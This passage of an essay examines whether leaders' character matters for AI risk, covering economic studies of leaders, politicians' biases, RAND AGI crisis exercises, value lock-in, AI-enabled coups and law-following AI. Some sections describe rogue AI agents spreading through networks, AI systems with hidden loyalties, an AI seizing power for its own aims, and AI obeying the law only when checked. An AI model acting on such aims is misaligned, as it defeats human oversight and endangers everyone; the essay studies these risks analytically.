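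But even if each of the three steps is likely, all three together may not be. Suppose that the probability of visible signs is 90%, that elites respond to them 80% of the time, and that their measures are adequate 70% of the time. The chance that all three happen is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

Muehlhauser doubted every step. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He also thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, citing the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and he expected their safety measures to fall short. These were impressions, and he asked for studies of how well elites make decisions. Several good studies exist, but almost none concern AI.

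### Deaths in office

It is hard to tell how much difference a leader makes, because leaders and events affect each other. An economy may grow because the president is good, but voters are also more likely to re-elect a president when the economy is growing. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has nothing to do with the economy, so these deaths change leaders almost as randomly as an experiment would.

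They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country, and deaths without usable growth figures. For each of the remaining 57 deaths, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around a death than at other times.

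The variance of the changes in growth was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. In these countries annual growth typically strayed from its average by about 6 percentage points, so a five-year average would stray by about 6 ÷ √5 = 2.7 points. To add 31% to the variance, leaders' effects on growth must have a standard deviation of about 2.7 × √0.31 = 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation above the average, better than roughly five in six, would therefore add about 1.5 points to growth every year. After eight years the economy would be about 12% larger than under an average leader.

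Growth did not consistently rise or fall after a leader's death, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Some changes were large, though. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, while Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Either could be a coincidence, so the pattern across all 57 deaths is better evidence. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five or six years before the real deaths, they found nothing unusual.

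The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken could not detect any effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect appeared only in those without political parties, where it was strong. They took this as support for Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions do not constrain them.

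### Leadership or luck

A study of 57 deaths is small, and the sudden loss of a leader might disrupt an economy no matter who takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, therefore used every change of leader, with growth figures from 1876 to 2010. They measured how much of the variation in growth seemed to depend on who was in office. Then they repeated the measurement 1,000 times, each time shuffling the order in which a country's leaders served but keeping each leader's tenure the same length.

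Suppose, for example, that leader A governs for two years with growth of 4% in each, and leader B then governs for one year with growth of 1%. Knowing who was in office explains all of the variation in growth. If we keep the growth figures in place but pretend that B served first, A's two years have growth of 4% and 1%, and knowing who was in office explains only a quarter of the variation. If leaders matter, the true order should usually explain more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

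Shuffling is necessary because luck can be mistaken for a leader's influence. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors to random periods, the mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment, and the real mayors explained no more than the shuffled ones. Some cities were growing or shrinking for long stretches, so whichever mayor was assigned to those years appeared responsible.

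For national leaders, only 3 of the 1,000 shuffled orders fitted the growth figures as well as the true one. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They also estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is close to Jones and Olken's figure. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. The shuffling method could find a false pattern if voters remove leaders after bad years, but growth predicted changes of leader only weakly, and simulations suggested that the resulting error was small.

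In the 35 countries that were democracies throughout, about half of the shuffled orders fitted as well as the true one, which is what chance alone would produce. In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings dispute that leaders matter more in autocracies. They estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor guide to that leader's real contribution, which is a problem for people who vote on the state of the economy.

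Even if the democratic result is right, it has two possible explanations, which Berry and Fowler cannot tell apart. Checks and balances may stop leaders from doing much good or harm. Or elections may pick people of similar quality, so that replacing one winner with another changes little, although replacing either with a random citizen might change a lot.

None of this measures how well a leader makes a single large decision. Growth results from many choices, most of them made by other people, so no growth figure could show whether Truman was right about the hydrogen bomb. Berry and Fowler also found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but a company's accounts would not reveal a dangerous decision about an AI system until after the harm was done.

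Jones and Olken's finding about constraints probably carries over better. If a leader's personal qualities matter most where nobody can stop him, they should also matter in a democracy wherever the law leaves a decision to one person, as American law does with the launch of nuclear weapons. So the lack of a visible effect in democracies is some reassurance about decisions that go through a legislature, but much less about those a president can make by order.

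### Able people with ordinary biases

Swedish data provide good evidence that elections can select able people. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, linked records of local and national politicians to the tests that the Swedish military once gave to nearly all young men. The tests measured cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed recruits to judge their capacity for leadership. On average, the politicians scored clearly higher on both than the people they represented, and this held within families. They also came from rich and poor backgrounds in roughly equal measure, so Sweden did not have to choose between ability and fair representation.

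This counts slightly against Brennan's view that ignorant electorates are unfit to choose, although in Sweden the parties do much of the choosing when they draw up their candidate lists. It also fits the idea that democracies show no leader effects because they filter out weak candidates. But a test taken at 18 is weak evidence of a minister's judgement 40 years later, and other democracies may select differently. Ability does seem to matter in office. Berry and Fowler report that Timothy Besley and colleagues re-examined leaders who died in office and found that growth rose if the successor was better educated than the dead leader and fell if the successor was less educated.

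Able people can still reason badly. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the kind of problems that psychologists use to reveal biases, and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. On the whole, the politicians did no better, even though they make public decisions for a living.

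In the standard version of one problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some participants choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others get the same choice in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Although the options are identical, the wording greatly affected the politicians' choices, and affected them slightly more than the citizens'.

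| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, when the options describe lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Gamble, when the options describe deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Extend a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Keep whichever economic plan is current policy | 67% | 64% |

The economic problem offered two plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each. Politicians were about twice as likely to choose the 3% plan when interviewers described it as current policy (69%) as when they described the 5% plan that way (34%). Citizens had much the same preference for whichever plan was described as current policy.

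The loan problem is meant to reveal the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what it has already cost. In the problem, a government has put $500 million into small-business loans and got back less than expected, and officials want another $100 million for one more year. Politicians were clearly more willing than citizens to agree. Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, by members of the research team, links this tendency to governments that continue obsolete building projects and costly wars.

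The details give less support to that interpretation. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, the officials in the problem forecast that the new money would come back in full and make up the earlier shortfall, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to say yes. If past losses were driving the answers, a larger loss should have produced more support, but 81% of politicians agreed after a loss of $200 million and 86% after a loss of $50 million. The study also had no version without a loss for comparison. The politicians may have trusted the officials' forecast more than the citizens did, which would be a different weakness, and perhaps a more important one for a leader who relies on experts.

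Politicians were not obviously more short-sighted than citizens. Given a choice between $10 million for a community centre within six months and a larger sum in two years, politicians needed an average of about $14.3 million to wait, and citizens about $14.6 million. Politicians were also more consistent: about 30% of them contradicted themselves, compared with half of the citizens. More surprisingly, their answers to the loan problem changed little if an election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote. This is weak evidence, since nobody's career depended on the answer, but it does not support the hope that the prospect of facing voters makes politicians reason more carefully.

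Several hundred lawmakers were interviewed face to face, a large number for this kind of research, but the citizens answered online and everyone answered alone. A president facing a real decision about AI would have staff, more time and much more at stake, all of which might reduce these biases. The effect of wording probably still applies to presidents, because it depends on how advisers present the options. An adviser could present the same estimate of the danger from an AI system as the number of people a halt would save or as the number who would die despite it. If presidents resemble these lawmakers, whoever writes the briefing has a good deal of influence over whether they gamble. The preference for current policy applies too, but it favours release where the law lets companies release systems without permission and waiting where they need a licence.

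### Which leaders go to war

Going to war is more like the decisions people worry about with AI than economic growth is, since a leader can start a war quickly and cannot easily undo it. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis gathered the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004, and used them in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015) to score each leader's willingness to take risks. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) reports that leaders were more willing to use force if they had taken part in a rebellion, or had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

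They offer an explanation for each. Most rebellions fail, so anyone who joins one is probably fond of risk, and a rebel who ends up in power has learned that taking risks works. People who served without fighting, such as Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm II, are familiar with military force but have never faced death in battle. They treat Jimmy Carter as an exception, since he served on submarines and saw no combat, but few people would call him an aggressive president. An earlier article by Horowitz and Stam, *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, found the same pattern in who starts wars and smaller armed disputes.

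A leader's taste for risk had a much larger effect in autocracies than in democracies, which fits Jones and Olken's finding about growth. But this evidence is weaker, because who came to power was not decided by chance, as it is when a leader dies at random. A country with hostile neighbours, for example, may produce both rebel leaders and wars. Jones and Olken found no change in war after leaders died, but they might well have missed a real effect because wars are so rare. *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review on War on the Rocks, compares the book's predictions to weather forecasts.

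Even a reliable risk score would be difficult to apply to AI. In a decision about war, attacking is usually the risky option, but leaders disagree about which option is risky with AI. A president who fears losing control of the technology will see rapid development as the greater risk, while one who fears China will see a pause that way, so a cautious president could choose either.

### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

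Exercises can at least illustrate how officials might form such beliefs in a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the government, has developed a series of two-hour exercises about AGI. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people play the heads of departments on the National Security Council. They receive news of a crisis, discuss it and recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

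*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that begins with a massive cyberattack nobody can trace. About a week into the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through networks worldwide. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also doubted that the United States could do much once the agents had spread so far.

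*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for the government's help. The players' advice depended on their beliefs about safety and the advantage of being first. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

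The largest published exercise had 119 participants, including senior government officials, across ten runs. Its scenario was an accidental pandemic caused by a virus that someone had designed with AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) again found that recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological dangers or changes them completely.

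So in all three scenarios, people with similar jobs and the same briefing disagreed mainly because they judged the facts differently. A president alone could hardly establish these facts, which included whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true. Aghion and Tirole would expect real authority in this situation to pass to whoever has the information. This also suggests that a government could do a lot to improve such decisions in advance by finding better ways to test AI systems and trace attacks.

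The exercises cannot show what a real president would do, because the players were advising an absent leader, knew it was a game and had two hours. RAND's researchers chose the scenarios and supplied the facts. Unlike Sheffer and colleagues, who randomly varied their wording, they did not randomly vary either one to see what changed the players' minds. RAND presents the exercises as a way to discover which questions matter and what preparations are missing. Four runs may be enough for that, but they are too few to say how often a group of officials would choose to race.

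Elected politicians have seldom taken part in anything comparable, at least in public. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security and industry experts to discuss how to prepare for AGI. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten the economy, national security and global stability, though they were unsure about the timing and the term "AGI" is contested. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary.

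### What leaders had noticed by 2026

Muehlhauser's doubt about visible signs has held up less well than his others. AI has improved in public, one model after another, and politicians have noticed. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects their remarks. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two members of the institute that Muehlhauser used to run. One American politician calls AI the "biggest technological threat we've faced since the invention of the atomic bomb". Another told a congressional committee that the latest predictions put human-level AI one to three years away. Several, from both parties, talk about losing control of AI.

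The website campaigns for action and chose the quotations to show that politicians are becoming aware of the danger, so we can't infer from them how common such views are. They do show that the warnings reached people in office before any catastrophe. Muehlhauser feared that visible signs might never come, but there have now been some, though a sudden jump in ability could still surprise everyone.

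One speaker in the collection comes close to the rule of thumb in the argument for hope, saying that nobody should ignore the danger while thoughtful people like "Dr. Hinton" worry about it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The rule got this politician's attention, but it may not help much with the next decision, since Nobel laureates can disagree, as they did in 1945 about using the atomic bomb. Another speaker had heard from some experts that AGI was a few years away and from others that it was decades away, if it was possible at all.

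Muehlhauser's pessimism looks better founded on the separate question of whether leaders act effectively on a warning. Asteroids are an unusually easy case because astronomers can calculate their paths, looking for them is cheap and no industry profits from a collision. With AI, the experts disagree, caution could cost companies and investors a great deal, and a rival country might use the delay to catch up. In RAND's race scenario, the players inclined to speed up were those most worried about China, although a loss of control would have endangered them as much as anybody. The argument for hope therefore overstates how reliably self-interest leads people to favour safety.

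By 2026 American officials were intervening in the release of new models, but it is much less clear that they were ready for a crisis. The players in RAND's cyberattack scenario wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and said that the United States had not thought one through or built the means to carry it out. They also wanted analysts who could quickly understand an unfamiliar AI model. Many pointed out that most people with that skill work for private companies, so in a real emergency a president might have to ask the company that built a system how dangerous it was.

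## From 2014: whether a few leaders could fix the long-run future

Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that whoever holds power when AI overtakes human abilities might settle how people live for thousands or even millions of years, far longer than the few weeks of crisis that RAND's players had to plan for. If they are right, a leader's character matters far more than the studies of economic growth suggest, because no successor could undo what a bad leader did.

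### Why a ruler's influence fades

So far, successors have usually been able to undo what a leader put in place. After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders abandoned much of his economic programme within a few years. Elections can replace a leader sooner than death does, and foreign rivals ended the rule of Napoleon and Hitler. A leader's own officials also obstruct them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Many of the largest changes in history, such as the shift from hunting to farming, happened without anyone deciding on them.

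Advanced AI could weaken each of these brakes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to copy his mind into a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have ruled indefinitely, with copies of himself filling the Politburo, the police and the army.

A ruler who did die might still choose the values of later generations. Until now, each generation has grown up with somewhat different values from its parents. That change could stop if most new minds are AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, or if parents can choose their children's preferences. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need secret police, because it could create a population that sincerely supported it. Rulers might also stop changing their own minds. A zealot with precise control over his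 own beliefs could ensure that no evidence ever weakened his faith.

Elections constrain rulers partly because rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests that even democracies could become autocratic once economies and armies no longer need human labour. Foreign rivals would no longer constrain a country's rulers if that country pulled far enough ahead. It might do so by being first to exploit resources in space, since the sun gives off over a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth.

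### What lock-in means

In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "singleton". According to *What is lock-in?*, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a dictator, an AI or a democratic world government, so a singleton is not necessarily bad. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined how one might arise. An AI system might improve so quickly that its abilities far exceeded those of all humanity combined. The system or the people controlling it could then take over before anyone caught up.

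Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took the argument further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). By their definition, which MacAskill adopts, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Suppose that ten sets of values each have an equal chance of guiding the world's most powerful governments in the far future, and that after some event only two still have a real chance. That event is a lock-in, even though nobody knows which of the two will prevail and much else may keep changing.

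The definition has no sharp boundary, since any important event reduces some uncertainty. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the good and bad possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He is not confident that the events that would cause the drop will happen.

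Under the proposed method of lock-in, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The government gives that AGI control of the police and army, or builds all its military robots so that they obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that do not. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the American constitution means. Two governments could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's systems worked.

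Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose each of five storage sites has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace whatever was lost. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, it is about one in 10,000. This calculation is much less reliable for deliberate attacks, because a war could destroy all five sites at once. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

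### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's case, from *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He pointed out that things can survive indefinitely and still change. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values shift. Software does not age as people do, but programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working.

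Hanson also doubted that one power would take over. Immortal rulers could compete with one another just as mortal ones do, and he thought only a sudden leap like the one in Bostrom's book could put one of them in charge of everything. He has long considered such a leap unlikely. He estimated that even a world government would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

His comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because no firm has ever been able to bring back its dead founder and ask whether it has strayed. But a revived Madison would still have to rule on inventions he had never imagined, and could do so in ways the living Madison would have hated. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI such a precise and durable goal, either. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his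 case in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

These doubts apply most strongly to claims that leaders could fix the future for millions of years. They give less reason to doubt that a regime could last two centuries, which would require only loyal enforcers and weak rivals. Such a regime could do enormous harm in that time, whether or not it counts as lock-in.

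### AI-enabled coups

A small group would first have to gain that much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how it might. The report comes from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. As he summarises it, AI creates three new dangers. AI systems could be loyal to a particular leader instead of to institutions. They could have loyalties that nobody can detect. And a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or developing weapons.

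A coup has always needed the help of many people, or at least their inaction. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson points out that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials who receive a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance will probably stall. An AI workforce designed for complete obedience would neither refuse nor stall. Using such a workforce would especially suit a sitting president, who can put obedient systems into the army and the civil service by ordinary means before misusing them.

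The danger from exclusive access became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* considers a scenario from the Forethought report in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking over others. The plotters would not need to defeat the whole army, because coups have often succeeded with few troops and good timing. Anthropic gave selected companies early access so they could fix their software first. The essay approves of this head start but objects to a private company choosing who received it.

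The coup scenario depends on armies having widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. It also assumes that the plotters have much better AI than the defenders. But rival companies tend to catch up quickly, and when they do, more groups can attempt a coup, though each has less of an advantage.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone could not easily have humans check an AI while using it to seize power, which would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power instead. This risk should deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not a reckless one.

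MacAskill's suggested defences include buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, testing for hidden loyalties and restricting what even senior executives can do with a company's models. Some defences conflict with others. For example, wider access to powerful models makes it harder for one group to monopolise them, but it also gives hackers better tools. The overall danger is much greater if governments replace soldiers and officials with AI before anyone can reliably test whom it obeys.

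People might also give a leader this power willingly. Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, at around 50% within five years. If events then moved ten times faster, a decision that now takes a government one day would in effect take ten. One response would be to let a trusted leader act alone, which he calls extremely dangerous. He would prefer democracies to use AI to speed up their own work. For example, Britain and Germany could each explain their constraints to AI negotiators, which might draft an arms agreement within a day. Human leaders would then accept or reject it, though the leaders' approval might become a formality.

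### Five ways to a stronger presidency

An American president might gain much of this power without a coup. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, described five ways this could happen in a lecture in October 2025. Four would expand what presidents can do, and the fifth would give them closer control over the officials who act for them. He thought none required AGI. He expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs and build large software projects by 2030 at the latest, and it was already doing both in 2026.

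He begins with emergency powers. Emergencies used to be rare and temporary, but constant AI-driven attacks on power grids and banks could give presidents a permanent reason to invoke emergency statutes. Monitoring of networks and payments might continue after a crisis that lasted only 48 hours. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, but not always. One of his examples is President Trump's use of emergency law to impose tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2026, though it took many months to do so.

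The second mechanism is perfect enforcement. Congress has set many harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors will ignore minor offences, partly for lack of time. AI could find nearly every offence. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts proceedings against them. The president could say that this only carries out the law, as the Constitution requires. But judges, hearings and detention places would still be scarce, and voters who were fined for every trivial offence might soon elect someone else. Rather than punish everyone, a president might be more tempted to record everyone's offences and punish only opponents.

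Third, AI could let the government dominate public debate. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not limit the government's own speech. In Rozenshtein's scenario, set in 2027, a scandal breaks and an AI system sends each voter a different defence of the president, while officials persuade social media companies to bury news of the congressional hearings. The law offers more protection than he acknowledges, since the Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. The president's opponents could also send millions of personalised messages, and it is unclear how many minds such messages change.

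Rozenshtein's fourth mechanism is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", in which national security secrecy hides AI that nobody can fully explain. He imagines foreign software probing the control systems of the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. A military AI detects it within 30 milliseconds, classifies it as preparation for an attack and, under standing instructions, knocks out the other country's air defences. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast and congressional leaders later from the news. The example does not fit his thesis very well, because the president decided nothing. Real authority belonged to whoever wrote the standing instructions, much as the order of July 25, 1945 let commanders drop a second atomic bomb without asking Truman. AI of this kind may strengthen the executive branch against Congress while weakening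 the elected president who heads it.

The last mechanism concerns the president's control of the executive branch. Presidents can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues and must leave the rest to nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines training an AI on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then passing every memo and draft rule through it. The system would infer a presidential position even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits. He reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump set up in 2025 to cut spending, had already used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them a choice between new terms and resignation.

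However, a guess about what the president would want is not the president's decision. Where the president has no opinion, the model's guess will depend on how somebody trained it. That person would gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and a president who reviewed only a sample of the decisions might not notice.

Rozenshtein is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. He suggests that Congress approve powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, limit emergencies to 30 or 60 days without renewal, and create an independent inspector general for AI. Presidents could veto such laws or interpret them narrowly. He also asks supporters of strong presidential control whether slow officials and dissenting experts are a defect, since they may help prevent tyranny.

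### Who should choose for the far future

Even if a leader did gain such power and was kind, the result could still be very bad. If an AI offered ten billion years of happy life on earth, on condition that nobody ever used resources outside the solar system, most presidents would probably accept. Anyone who thinks good lives elsewhere matter as much as good lives here would see this as a terrible mistake, because it would rule out nearly all the good lives that could ever exist.

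The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted no one to make that choice directly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI that would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. His definition, quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and includes what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed, and people's own wishes would determine how the AI worked them out. Its builders would not write down a list of values, since, as he put it in *What I Think, If Not Why*, "the good guys do not directly impress their personal values" on such a system.

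For instance, if most people accepted a practice today but nearly all would reject it once they understood it, the AI would follow the informed judgement. If people would still disagree after reflection, the AI would have no common wish to follow.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Learning changes what people want, so a wiser version of a person might care about things that mean nothing to the original. Under coherent extrapolated volition, people's wishes are also supposed to determine how the AI improves their wishes, but the AI needs some method to discover those wishes first, and the AI's builders would have to choose that method. Many tyrants have claimed to know what the people really wanted. Ordinary citizens could not check such a claim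 from an AI, so it would fail Christiano's test of public equality.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar idea to the people who build AGI. He would have preferred a competent worldwide effort to guide the transition, but since none existed, he expected a small group would have to act to prevent a catastrophe. He thought this group must not impose its own values on the future. It should make the world safe from destructive AI, then hand the larger choices to a process that leaves room for moral progress. If the Romans had fixed their morals forever, people would still own slaves. Soares thought it should not matter which group did this, as long as it did it properly.

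But it matters a great deal whether the group does it properly. Soares was encouraged that the serious researchers he knew all wanted to avoid imposing their values, but people who have never held power are poor evidence of how people with power behave. His plan still depends on the group's character, if only for the single decision to hand power on. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend centuries, if necessary, debating what to do. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to protect such a debate would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might also object, because a future left free to develop could include torture.

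Elected leaders can reply that somebody has to make lasting choices, and that they have a better claim to do so than a laboratory's staff. Democracies make such choices deliberately. In 1949 delegates chosen by elected state parliaments wrote West Germany's constitution, and they prohibited any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. They had seen a democracy destroy itself, and few people now think they should have left the matter open. Waiting has lasting effects too, because people die of diseases that a bolder government might have cured. Even MacAskill accepts that a society must lock in some institutions to prevent something worse from being locked in.

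This is a good argument for permanent rules that protect later people's power to choose. It is a much weaker argument for choosing what those people will value, since they cannot vote on it. The German constitution also allows Germans to replace it with a new one. If a government used AI to enforce its constitution for ever, its citizens might be unable to replace it.

### Making less depend on character

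Most practical proposals try to limit how much any one leader can settle. MacAskill would delay the choices that are hardest to undo, such as the division of resources in space. He told Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that nobody understands the best possible future well enough to aim directly for it. He thinks leaders also have selfish reasons to accept delay. If AI makes the world vastly richer, a guaranteed 80% of the gains is better for a country than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. But a step that is reversible in law may not be reversible in practice, for example when the person using a surveillance system also controls whether it can be switched off.

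An expiry date forces somebody to decide again whether to keep a rule. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation", a passage that MacAskill quotes. One entrenched rule in the American constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would affect the slave trade, and it lapsed that year. Another, that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without consenting, has no end date and is still in force.

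Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Countries set up Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, under interim agreements, and permanent ones took effect nine years later. MacAskill thinks the interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. He suggests that a law on AI might lapse after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, since a great deal could happen in one year. Judging by America's emergency laws, the person who uses a power should not be the one who renews it.

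Another approach is to require several people's consent. Suppose that a president, a legislative leader and a judge would each have a 20% chance of approving a harmful act and a 90% chance of approving a good one, and that they judge independently. Requiring all three to agree lowers the chance of approval to 0.8% (0.2³) for a harmful act, but also to 72.9% (0.9³) for a good one.

| Rule | Harmful acts approved | Good acts approved |
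|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three, judging independently | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three, judging independently | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| All three, independent only half the time | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| All three, who always agree | 20% | 90% |

With these numbers, letting any two of the three decide blocks more harmful proposals and approves more good ones than relying on one person. Requiring all three to agree blocks another 9.6 of every 100 harmful proposals, but also another 24.3 of every 100 good ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, requiring unanimity is worthwhile only when a harmful act does at least two and a half times as much damage as a good one does good. An act that could lock in a bad government would easily meet that condition, but most government business would not.

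As with a second key for nuclear launches, the protection depends on independent judgement. It disappears if the three always agree, and if they decide as a bloc half the time, they still approve 10.4% of harmful proposals. A leader can also keep asking, and if the three judged a harmful proposal afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval in 100 attempts would be about 55%.

AI could also restore the check that human officials provide, if its designers made it refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey the law, because agents as competent as human experts will be able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. It proposes giving such agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a partial precedent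 in Spanish law, which already recognises some entities that are not legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that governments should not entrust their powers to AI agents until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

Law-following AI would help most against a leader who needs many agents to do something plainly illegal, such as arresting the members of a parliament. It would help less where the law is unclear, and Rozenshtein notes that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. An AI might also obey the law only when it expected somebody to check. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the technology only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

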